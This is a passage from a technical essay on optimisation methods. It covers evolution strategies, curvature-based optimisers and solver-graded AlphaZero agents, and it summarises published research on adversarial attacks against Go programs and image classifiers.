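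In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found a larger role for SGD. They used SGD and random guessing of weights to find networks of different widths and depths that fitted a small training set perfectly. Extra width improved accuracy on new images only in the networks trained with SGD, so that benefit came from SGD. Extra depth reduced accuracy with both methods, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

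The amount of data may explain why experiments disagree. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights can take only two values. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, including combinations far too rare to find by guessing. Gradient training's advantage over choosing randomly among settings that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. Madhow and Wang's theorem fits this pattern. In the earlier example, their bound on the error was about $10{,}000/n$. With 1,000 examples, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out, but with a million it is 1%.

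With enough data, the space of weights probably explains much of why a trained network generalises, but gradient descent explains how training finds a solution at all. If each label were guessed independently, getting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images right would take about $10^{50{,}000}$ attempts. A random network's answers are not independent, which improves the odds, but nobody expects them to improve enough to make random search practical.

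### Searching without slopes

Evolution strategies are a less extreme alternative. They make $N$ copies of a network, add random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy, and score the copies on the task. If $R_i$ is a copy's score relative to the average, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The weights move towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly. A genetic algorithm skips the averaging. It keeps the best networks, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats.

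Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms are decades old, but researchers first applied them to deep networks on a large scale in 2017. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based approach. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used a genetic algorithm to evolve game-playing networks with about four million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 2017 experiment in which evolution strategies came close to SGD on a convolutional network with about three million weights, if the population was large enough. In 2024, another group used a genetic algorithm to adjust 9.5 million weights in a language model, but the algorithm did worse than Adam.

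The difficulty with larger networks is that each copy reveals only whether one random direction was good or bad. In a network with $d$ weights, a random direction typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the steepest slope. For a billion weights that is one part in 32,000. Averaging over many copies gives an estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$, and where the score changes in nearly a straight line, its expected squared error is

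$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives a version of this formula for a single table of weights. One such table in the language model Qwen3-8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. Reducing the error to the size of the gradient itself would take about 17 million random directions. Backpropagation computes the gradient for a batch exactly, using about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

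Moving all that noise in and out of a chip's memory is slow too. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid most of this by building the noise for each table from one random number per row and one per column. A 4,096-by-4,096 table then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate for a table of that size.

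Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small language model from scratch, with whole-number weights and no gradients. A population of two did badly. A population of 1,048,576 reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with SGD on batches of the same size. Evolving the model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. The two networks had different designs, so the gap in loss cannot be attributed to the search method alone, but the result shows that search without gradients can train a language model if it has far more computation.

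### Why pretraining makes weak search work

Language models first learn to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining that uses gradient descent. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Methods that don't use gradients have done surprisingly well at fine-tuning.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several models with a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared this method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and allowed each method the same number of attempts at training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the better of two settings for GRPO.

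| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Whether an answer is right or wrong has no slope, so PPO and GRPO must estimate one from sampled answers, and their estimates are noisy too. This result is therefore not evidence against exact gradients. Other comparisons were closer. Sarkar and colleagues got about the same results from evolution strategies and GRPO on Qwen models, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports similar accuracy from the two methods, although they changed the weights differently.

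By the formula, 30 copies should be far too few for billions of weights, but an error in the estimate does harm only in directions that affect the score. If only $k$ directions matter and the rest are flat, the squared error within those $k$ is $(k+1)/N$ times the squared gradient, however many weights the network has. With $k = 20$ and $N = 30$, that ratio is 0.7, and the search can make progress. Qiu and colleagues suggest that something like this might explain their result, but they did not test it. Some support comes from a 2026 experiment that taught a pretrained model to solve mathematical problems by changing only 13 parameters. Reducing the noise still helps. Kaya and Hashemi halved the squared error of the estimate with the same number of runs, which raised scores on a set of competition mathematics problems by 8 to 12 percentage points in the same training time.

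Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed the repeated steps. Their method, RandOpt, makes several thousand copies of a pretrained model, adds random noise to each, scores them on some training questions, and answers new questions by a vote among the best 50. With the same training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most of their tests. One run with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes on a large cluster and reached 70% on Countdown.

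Some of that success comes from the voting. Keeping only the single best guess worked much less well, and when the other methods could also take a vote over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown. Some of it is also superficial. On school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised one model's score by 12.3 percentage points by solving problems the model had previously got wrong, and by another 19.0 points by putting already correct answers into the format the marking program required.

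Gan and Isola measured the share of random changes that improve a model's score by at least a given margin, to explain why guessing works. If that share is one in a hundred, 5,000 guesses should include about 50 improvements. The share rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved versions were better at one task and worse at others.

In a small experiment on what pretraining contributes, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including sine waves, straight lines and sawtooth patterns. They then tried 1,000 random changes to its weights, and some of the resulting networks could continue a particular straight line. Without pretraining, random changes of the same size hardly affected the network's output, and none of the resulting networks came close. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes did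 not improve it.

The same pattern held for language models. Guessing weights without pretraining scored close to zero at every model size. Guessing also did not help GPT-2, a pretrained model with about 0.1 billion parameters, but large gains began at around 1.5 billion parameters. So weak search is enough for fine-tuning because gradient descent has already brought the weights to a region where good settings are common.

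### Measured gains from stronger steps

Methods that use curvature aim to take better steps than plain gradient descent. Suppose the loss is $50x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$, with a curvature of 100 along $x$ and 1 along $y$. Any step size above 0.02 makes $x$ diverge. A step size of 0.01 brings $x$ to zero in one step but shrinks $y$ by only 1% per step, so $y$ takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Newton's method divides each slope by its own curvature and reaches the bottom in one step. Adam's separate step size for each weight offers some of this benefit, but only when the steep and shallow directions line up with individual weights. In general, the correction needs a curvature for every pair of weights, which for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights means about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ numbers. Shampoo, a method from 2018, keeps only one table for the rows and one for the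 columns, about 34 million numbers in total, built from recent gradients as a rough substitute for curvature. SOAP runs Adam along the directions that Shampoo identifies. Muon stores no such tables and evens out each step directly. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon applies only to tables of weights, and the rest of the network is trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

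These methods do reach lower losses. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives the loss on held-out text for language models of three sizes:

| Optimiser | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 |

At the largest size, SOAP's lead over AdamW is 0.056, which means the SOAP model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 6% higher on average. SOAP's running records take 4.5 times as much memory as AdamW's, while Muon's take half as much as AdamW's.

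Developers usually describe a new optimiser's gain as a speed-up over AdamW. A speed-up of 1.3 means AdamW would need 1.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. Published figures for Muon range from 1.1 to 2 or more. To find out why, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers with equal care in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). For models with 300 and 520 million parameters, SOAP's speed-up was 1.2 to 1.3, a little below the 1.4 its developers had reported. The best speed-ups shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 at 100 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion.

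Wen and colleagues blame many of the higher claims on unfair comparisons. Some developers tuned their own method more carefully than AdamW, and others compared models partway through training. Engineers usually reduce the step size towards zero by the end of a run, which lowers the loss a good deal, so a lead in the middle may not last. A well-known claim that Muon doubles training speed rests partly on models whose step size had not finished falling.

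The effect in the largest models is less clear. At NVIDIA, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026) trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. Their advantage was clearest with huge batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. SOAP had been unstable with large batches until the team modified it.

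Gains also vary outside language. Shampoo won one track of AlgoPerf, a contest that measures training time on several tasks, including image recognition. On image-style generative models of physical systems, *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that SOAP and Muon ended with a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of passes through the data. But each pass took 1.72 times as long with SOAP and 1.45 times with Muon, which removed much of the advantage. In *Beyond Adam* (2026), networks learned to predict the forces between atoms. SOAP beat AdamW on both materials tested, liquid water and a solid. Muon beat AdamW on the solid but did consistently worse on water.

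### A deeper minimum that predicted less well

The optimisers in those comparisons mostly take better steps from noisy gradients. In February 2026, Yu and Morozov tested a more thorough search in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*. They compared SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from how the gradient changed over its last few steps. Their version of L-BFGS used all the training images at every step and, after choosing a direction, tried different distances along it to find the one with the lowest loss.

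Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Of the three that classified digits, one had two plain hidden layers, one was convolutional, and one read each image as a sequence. The fourth, an autoencoder, compressed each image and reconstructed it. All had tens of thousands of parameters. They trained every network from 75 random starting points with each method and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. They saved the weights from each run at its lowest training loss and again at its lowest test loss.

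L-BFGS, the stronger search method, reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD on all four networks. The lowest test losses were about the same for the two methods. But as L-BFGS kept lowering the training loss of the three classifiers, their test loss, measured on new images, rose sharply, while the classifiers trained with SGD got worse much more slowly.

The two methods also found different kinds of solutions. Yu and Morozov took 300 pairs of solutions from each method and looked for a curved path joining each pair that kept the loss as low as possible. Except in the autoencoder, the highest loss on the path was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS ones. The L-BFGS weights were also larger and more spread out. In the network that read images as sequences, their standard deviation at the lowest training loss was 0.73, compared with 0.32 for SGD.

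Large weights may explain part of the rise in test loss. Once a classifier gets every training image right, scaling up its output scores makes it more confident and lowers the training loss further. But it also raises the loss on any test images the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a network choosing between two digits gives the right one a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. Doubling the scores cuts that probability to about 0.012 and raises the loss to 4.4 without changing the network's answer. Yu and Morozov report losses but not the share of digits classified correctly, so the L-BFGS networks' higher test loss may come more from overconfidence than from extra errors. The autoencoder, whose loss does not fall with confidence in this way, showed no strong overfitting.

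The experiment is also limited by its tiny networks and easy task. Unlike SGD, L-BFGS used curvature, chose its step size differently and did not use random batches, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. L-BFGS did no harm if it was stopped in time. Yu and Morozov chose the stopping point by looking at the test images, which makes both methods look slightly better than they would in practice.

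### Equal losses, different solutions

Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on optimisers focuses too much on speed. They said that an optimiser also influences which solution training finds, and that developers could choose or design one to get the kind of solution they want.

The linear model from the previous section has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5, so it fits whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at $(1, 2)$, because the slope for $w_2$ is always twice the slope for $w_1$. Adam divides each slope by its own recent size, so both weights move by equal amounts and end at $(5/3, 5/3)$. The training loss is zero either way, but for a new example with inputs 2 and 1, gradient descent's solution predicts 4 and Adam's predicts 5. Neither optimiser is stronger here, and which one predicts better depends on the true relationship between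 inputs and target.

Something similar can happen in real networks. In the tests on physical systems, networks trained with an optimiser called ScheduleFree reached losses similar to those of other networks, but the trajectories they generated differed in quality from those of the other networks.

### Update rules found by machines

People designed all of these optimisers, but computers can search for update rules too. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search over short programs to find an update rule called Lion. It blends the current gradient with earlier ones and keeps only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount. The team reported that Lion cut the computation for training some image models by up to a factor of five. Lion has not displaced AdamW, which was still the standard of comparison for new optimisers in 2026.

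In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a better rule for reinforcement learning. Normally, people write the formula that turns a player's experience into targets for its network. Oh and colleagues had a second network produce the targets instead. Many players learned from these targets in different games, and gradient descent adjusted the second network so that players trained on its targets scored higher. The rule found on 57 Atari games beat the best hand-designed rules on those games, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. A rule developed on a wider range of games worked even better on unfamiliar tasks.

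Most of this gain came from better training targets. Gradient descent still trained both the players and the network that supplied their targets. AlphaGo Zero had improved on AlphaGo in much the same way, with better targets from its tree search.

### When a lower loss is a better result

SOAP's gains and L-BFGS's failure on handwritten digits are compatible because the two kinds of training use data differently. A language model in pretraining sees most passages only once or a few times, so it has little chance to memorise them, and an optimiser that lowers the training loss usually lowers the loss on new text too. The digit networks were trained on the same 50,000 images repeatedly. Past a certain point, an optimiser could lower their training loss further only by fitting details that did not carry over to new images.

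Whether a stronger training method produces a better network depends largely on whether there is enough data for lower training error to reliably mean better predictions. AlphaGo's first value network memorised its training games, so a stronger optimiser could have lowered its training error without improving its predictions. The later one learned from far more games and did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, so lowering its training error further would probably have improved its predictions too. In experiments so far, stronger methods have mostly saved time, typically about 10% to 30% of the training that a well-tuned AdamW would need, and they have sometimes led to a different solution.

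## How far from perfect are the superhuman systems?

If superhuman programs already played almost perfectly, a stronger optimiser would have little left to find. Beating every person doesn't show that they play that well, because people may be far from perfect too. Some games allow a direct check of how close programs are to perfect play, and the results suggest they often have plenty of room to improve. Opponents who otherwise play badly can also beat Go programs by steering the game into rare positions that the programs misjudge.

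### Games with exact answers

A perfect player chooses a best move in every legal position, even positions its own games would never reach. Such a move always exists in games like chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and luck plays no part. A computer can find it by working backwards from finished games. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. Any other position is a draw. Working back to the start would take far too long for chess or full-sized Go, but it is feasible for some smaller games. A program that does this, called a solver, can mark every move as right or wrong.

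In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used solvers to grade agents they had trained with the AlphaZero method. One game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The starting player can force a win, but only by opening in the middle column.

Three separately trained agents played 60 games against themselves. They chose an optimal move on 78.5% of turns, and every game contained at least one mistake. On average, the first mistake came by the second move.

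A whole game without a mistake is a demanding standard. The games lasted about 36 moves, and if every move had an independent 78.5% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect game would be

$$0.785^{36} \approx 0.00016,$$

or about one in 6,000. To play half of its games perfectly, an agent would need to be right about 98% of the time.

The solver also marks a move wrong if it delays a win or hastens a loss. In one 39-move game that Kong and colleagues list in full, the agent made eight moves that the solver marked wrong, but only five changed the result that best play would bring. The first player's opening disc, in the sixth column, turned a win into a loss. The second player later made a move that reduced its win to a draw, but the first player's next move made the position a win for the second player again. Two more errors by the second player then let the first player win.

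Experienced Connect Four players know to open in the middle column, so an agent that opens in the sixth is probably not superhuman. The experiment is better evidence of how close the AlphaZero method gets to perfect play with little compute than of how close superhuman systems get.

### A game with one winning move in 110

The other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

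In Chomp, the first player can always win on a board of more than one square. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right corner. If the opponent has no winning reply, that move wins. If the opponent does have one, the first player could have made it at the start and left the same board, because it would have removed the corner as well. The argument proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't show which move it is.

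On a square board, the first player can win with a simple strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copy in one whatever the opponent does in the other. The agents found this strategy in the sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards. Boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 have no such simple strategy, and the agents chose a winning move on only 60.9% and 47.4% of the turns that offered one. On the larger board, just one of the 110 possible opening moves wins. In a sample game on that board, the agent missed a winning move on each of the first three turns, then chose one whenever it was available as the board shrank.

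Kong and colleagues trained each Connect Four agent on only 14,000 self-play games (20 rounds of 700) and each Chomp agent on 7,000 (10 rounds of 700). AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games, 350 times as many as each Connect Four agent had. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what a full-scale run would achieve.

A second set of agents shows that the number of games was not the only limit. Kong and colleagues kept the network, search and number of games the same, but added a loss term that rewarded the network for favouring the solver's moves. For each kind of agent, the table gives the share of graded turns on which it chose an optimal move, and how many of its 60 games had no mistakes.

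| Game | Standard agent | Perfect games | With solver's moves | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 | 94.8% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 | 84.9% | 0 |

The network could learn nearly perfect Chomp from 7,000 games if it had the right targets, so the targets from its own search and self-play probably limited its play. Go has no solver to provide better targets. Even the agent with 60 perfect games on the larger board did not always play perfectly. When Kong and colleagues started it from positions reached by random moves, it chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 cases.

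Self-play can also preserve errors. In the standard agents' Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that were lost for them, because the opponent failed to take advantage. A network that trains on such a game learns to rate a lost position as a win. The next search relies on that rating, so the mistake can carry over into the next set of training games. Kong and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, but they did not vary the search budget or the network to test it.

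### Nim

In Nim, players take any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A short rule gives perfect play. Write the heap sizes in binary, one above another, and count the ones in each column. The player to move is losing exactly when every count is even. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are

$$011, \quad 100, \quad 101,$$

and the middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win. Taking two objects from the heap of three leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column is even.

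In 2022, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis reported that AlphaZero-style agents could learn Nim with a few heaps, but that learning slowed sharply as the number of heaps grew. The likely reason is that the rule for who is winning is a set of parity functions, which give gradient descent almost no slope to follow. If you can't see one heap, you usually can't tell from the others who is winning, whereas half of a Go board gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Kong and colleagues summarise the argument by saying that such agents can become champions without becoming experts, meaning that they can beat the opponents they meet without learning the structure that determines the right move.

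Riis later proposed giving the network several recent positions instead of one, to show how the Nim heaps had changed. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp, and it did not help. On the 9 by 10 board, agents given several positions chose a winning move on 48.3% of the turns where one existed, compared with 60.9% for agents given a single position. On the 10 by 11 board, the two kinds did about equally well. A move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so recent positions may be less informative than in Nim.

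### Approaching perfection with more computation

In experiments published in 2021, Andy Jones measured how the gap between trained agents and perfect play changes with more training. He used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could compare his AlphaZero-style agents with perfect play as well as with one another.

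On each board, very small amounts of training had no effect. Beyond a certain point, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, until it levelled off at perfect play. At that rate, an agent with twice its opponent's training would win about 70% of games.

So the AlphaZero loop can reach perfect play, at least in a small game. But adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. At that rate, an 11 by 11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9 by 9 board, and a 19 by 19 board about 280 million times as much. Nobody knows whether the trend continues that far, and it was measured in a different game from Go.

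Chess allows a partial test of a superhuman program, because endgame tables list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. In 2021, Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with these tables. Without search, the network sometimes chose moves that gave up a win or a draw. Search removed most of those mistakes, but not all. These endgames are among the simplest positions in chess, so the result does not measure how often Leela makes mistakes with a full board.

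### How much room is left in Go?

Nobody has solved Go on the full board, and even the 9 by 9 game is still under study. KataGo's developers publish large tables of openings for the smaller board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a release with about 70% more data than the last. Most of the openings that the earlier tables rated as draws kept that rating, but the ratings of some variations changed a lot.

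On the full board, handicap games give an indirect measure of how far KataGo is from perfect play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones on the board. His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, even with a handicap, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). In the third he avoided complicated fighting and built secure territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours for that game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

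The two stones put Shin about 18.5 points ahead at the start. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so his mistakes lost him about 14 and 7 points more than KataGo's did. These figures measure only the difference between the two players, so the size of KataGo's own errors is unknown. If KataGo made no mistakes, Shin, the best human player, was only about 7 to 14 points per game from perfect. If KataGo lost 10 points per game to mistakes, Shin lost about 17 to 24.

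There are signs that KataGo can still improve. In March 2026, the KataGo project released a strong new network that a contributor had trained with a new optimiser, mostly on the project's existing public data. It is unclear how much of the network's strength comes from the optimiser. In Chomp, Connect Four and chess endgames, where solvers can check the moves, there was certainly room for a better training method to improve play. There very probably is in full-sized Go too, although nobody can say how much.

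### Beating KataGo by playing badly

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program to beat it. The attacking program learned by the AlphaZero method with two changes. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and when its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It could run that network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The attacker started from random weights and practised on early, weaker versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.

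The attacker first learned to exploit the way a game of Go ends. A game finishes when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on a literal count of the score. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The team blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained the attacker again.

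The second attack is much harder to stop. The attacker builds a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. This is called the cyclic attack because the captured stones form a loop. Amateurs learn to see the danger, but KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring.

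The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. More search helped KataGo only slowly. With ten million simulations per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

KataGo beats the best professionals and the attacking program beats KataGo, yet amateurs easily beat the attacking program. Elo ratings put every player on a single scale, so they cannot describe a circle like this. KataGo's rating is a fair guide to its results against ordinary opponents, but not to its results against the attacking program.

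People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Others have since repeated the attack against several leading Go programs, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo.

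### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after more training against an improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly, training new attackers against each finished, defended program. The table shows the attackers' best results when the defender ran 65,536 simulations per move.

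| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

The first defence had been running for a year by December 2023, but a new cyclic attack still won 65% of games against that month's network at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. A different attack made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, which let the attacker revive a group that had seemed dead. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but did worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another cyclic attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, as shown in the table.

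In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced, and could still beat the earlier ones. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as KataGo, nevertheless won 42% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. A second attacker, which had never met the intermediate versions and was trained with less than a twentieth of KataGo's computation, won 81% when KataGo ran 512 simulations. Deeper search did work against this attacker, which won only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096.

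All the attackers from the nine rounds used some form of the cyclic attack. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every version in much the same way. KataGo seemed to learn each version separately rather than the general rule that a surrounded ring can die.

The third defence tested a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the weakness might come from using convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might judge a group's safety by a local rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings. Transformers can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go using only games against itself, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in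 Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 simulations per move. With twice as many simulations, it lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. At 512 simulations, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo.

Architecture may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games that the cyclic attacker had played, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 24% for the mixed network and 70% for a purely convolutional one. The mixed network also scored 80%, up from 59%, at reading ladders, the long zigzag chases that beginners learn to follow. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. Ju and colleagues also used games from an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues'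 defences had held up well too until someone trained a new attacker.

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that would set this trap, so its training does little to reward learning the defence. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents. Defending against any one attack takes fairly little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all. Finding the attacks currently takes much more computation, 18 times as much as training the defender in the nine-round experiment.

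### Why a high average can hide a bad weakness

In theory, self-play should remove weaknesses like this one. Some idealised forms of it provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training lowers an average loss over the positions that come up in its own games. If position $s$ comes up with frequency $p(s)$ and the network's loss there is $\ell(s)$, training reduces

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\ell(s),$$

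while an attacker looks for a position where $\ell(s)$ is large and then makes it common.

Suppose a dangerous ring decides one ordinary game in 100,000, and KataGo loses every such game. Learning to handle rings would raise its win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, which no normal test would detect. Gradient descent would also do little to fix the problem, because those positions add almost nothing to the average slope. But an attacker who can force a ring in nearly every game can use the same weakness to win 97% of the time.

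Greater average strength is therefore not enough to make a program reliable in the worst case. A better optimiser could produce a program that has a lower average loss, gains hundreds of Elo points against ordinary opponents and still loses to the cyclic attack. The solver tests, by contrast, found mistakes that the Chomp agents made in their own ordinary games, and correcting those would raise their average results.

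### Images altered to fool a classifier

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make AlexNet misclassify photographs by changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. In one set of examples, the network labelled a school bus, a temple and several other things as ostriches. They found the changes by using a version of L-BFGS to adjust the pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. Other networks often misclassified the altered images, called adversarial examples, too, including some networks trained on different photographs.

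Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained a year later why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose that part of a network adds up its inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. Raising every input with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$, and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount, changes the total by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total changes by about 10.5. If the total is a category's raw score, a rise of that size multiplies the category's odds by more than 30,000. Random changes of the same size to the inputs would mostly cancel, typically changing the total by 0.03. This is why a classifier can classify images correctly despite ordinary noise yet fail when someone chooses the noise to suit its weights.

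That explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network's weights make it sensitive to patterns that people can't see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these patterns are real clues to what is in the picture. They slightly altered each training image from CIFAR-10 so that an existing network would put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, since a picture that looked like a cat might be labelled "ship".

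Next they trained a new network on these mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs. It correctly identified about 63% of them, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible objects in the training images had nothing to do with the labels, so the network must have learned from the invisible patterns. Those patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and help to identify what they show. They are useful but fragile, because a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse them. Separate networks learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another.

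Nobody has shown that this explains KataGo's trouble with rings. The image attack also relies on changes that no camera would produce, whereas the Go attacker only makes legal moves. But if KataGo does use the local rule its developer suspected, that rule is a similar shortcut, since it works in nearly every game and an opponent can easily exploit it.

Training on adversarial examples makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it takes much more computation and often lowers their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go involves no such trade-off in principle, because a perfect player would beat both strong opponents and attackers. For photographs, the fragile patterns help with the task that training rewards. Nothing in the loss would push a stronger optimiser to discard them, and it might learn to use them more.

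## Does the success of a crude search show that a better one would be far more capable?

Gradient descent is a crude search, and it has helped to produce systems that beat people. The inference that a better search would be far more capable has five steps:

1. Gradient descent is crude. It follows the local slope and may miss much better networks.
2. Systems trained with it have passed human level at Go and on some image recognition tests.
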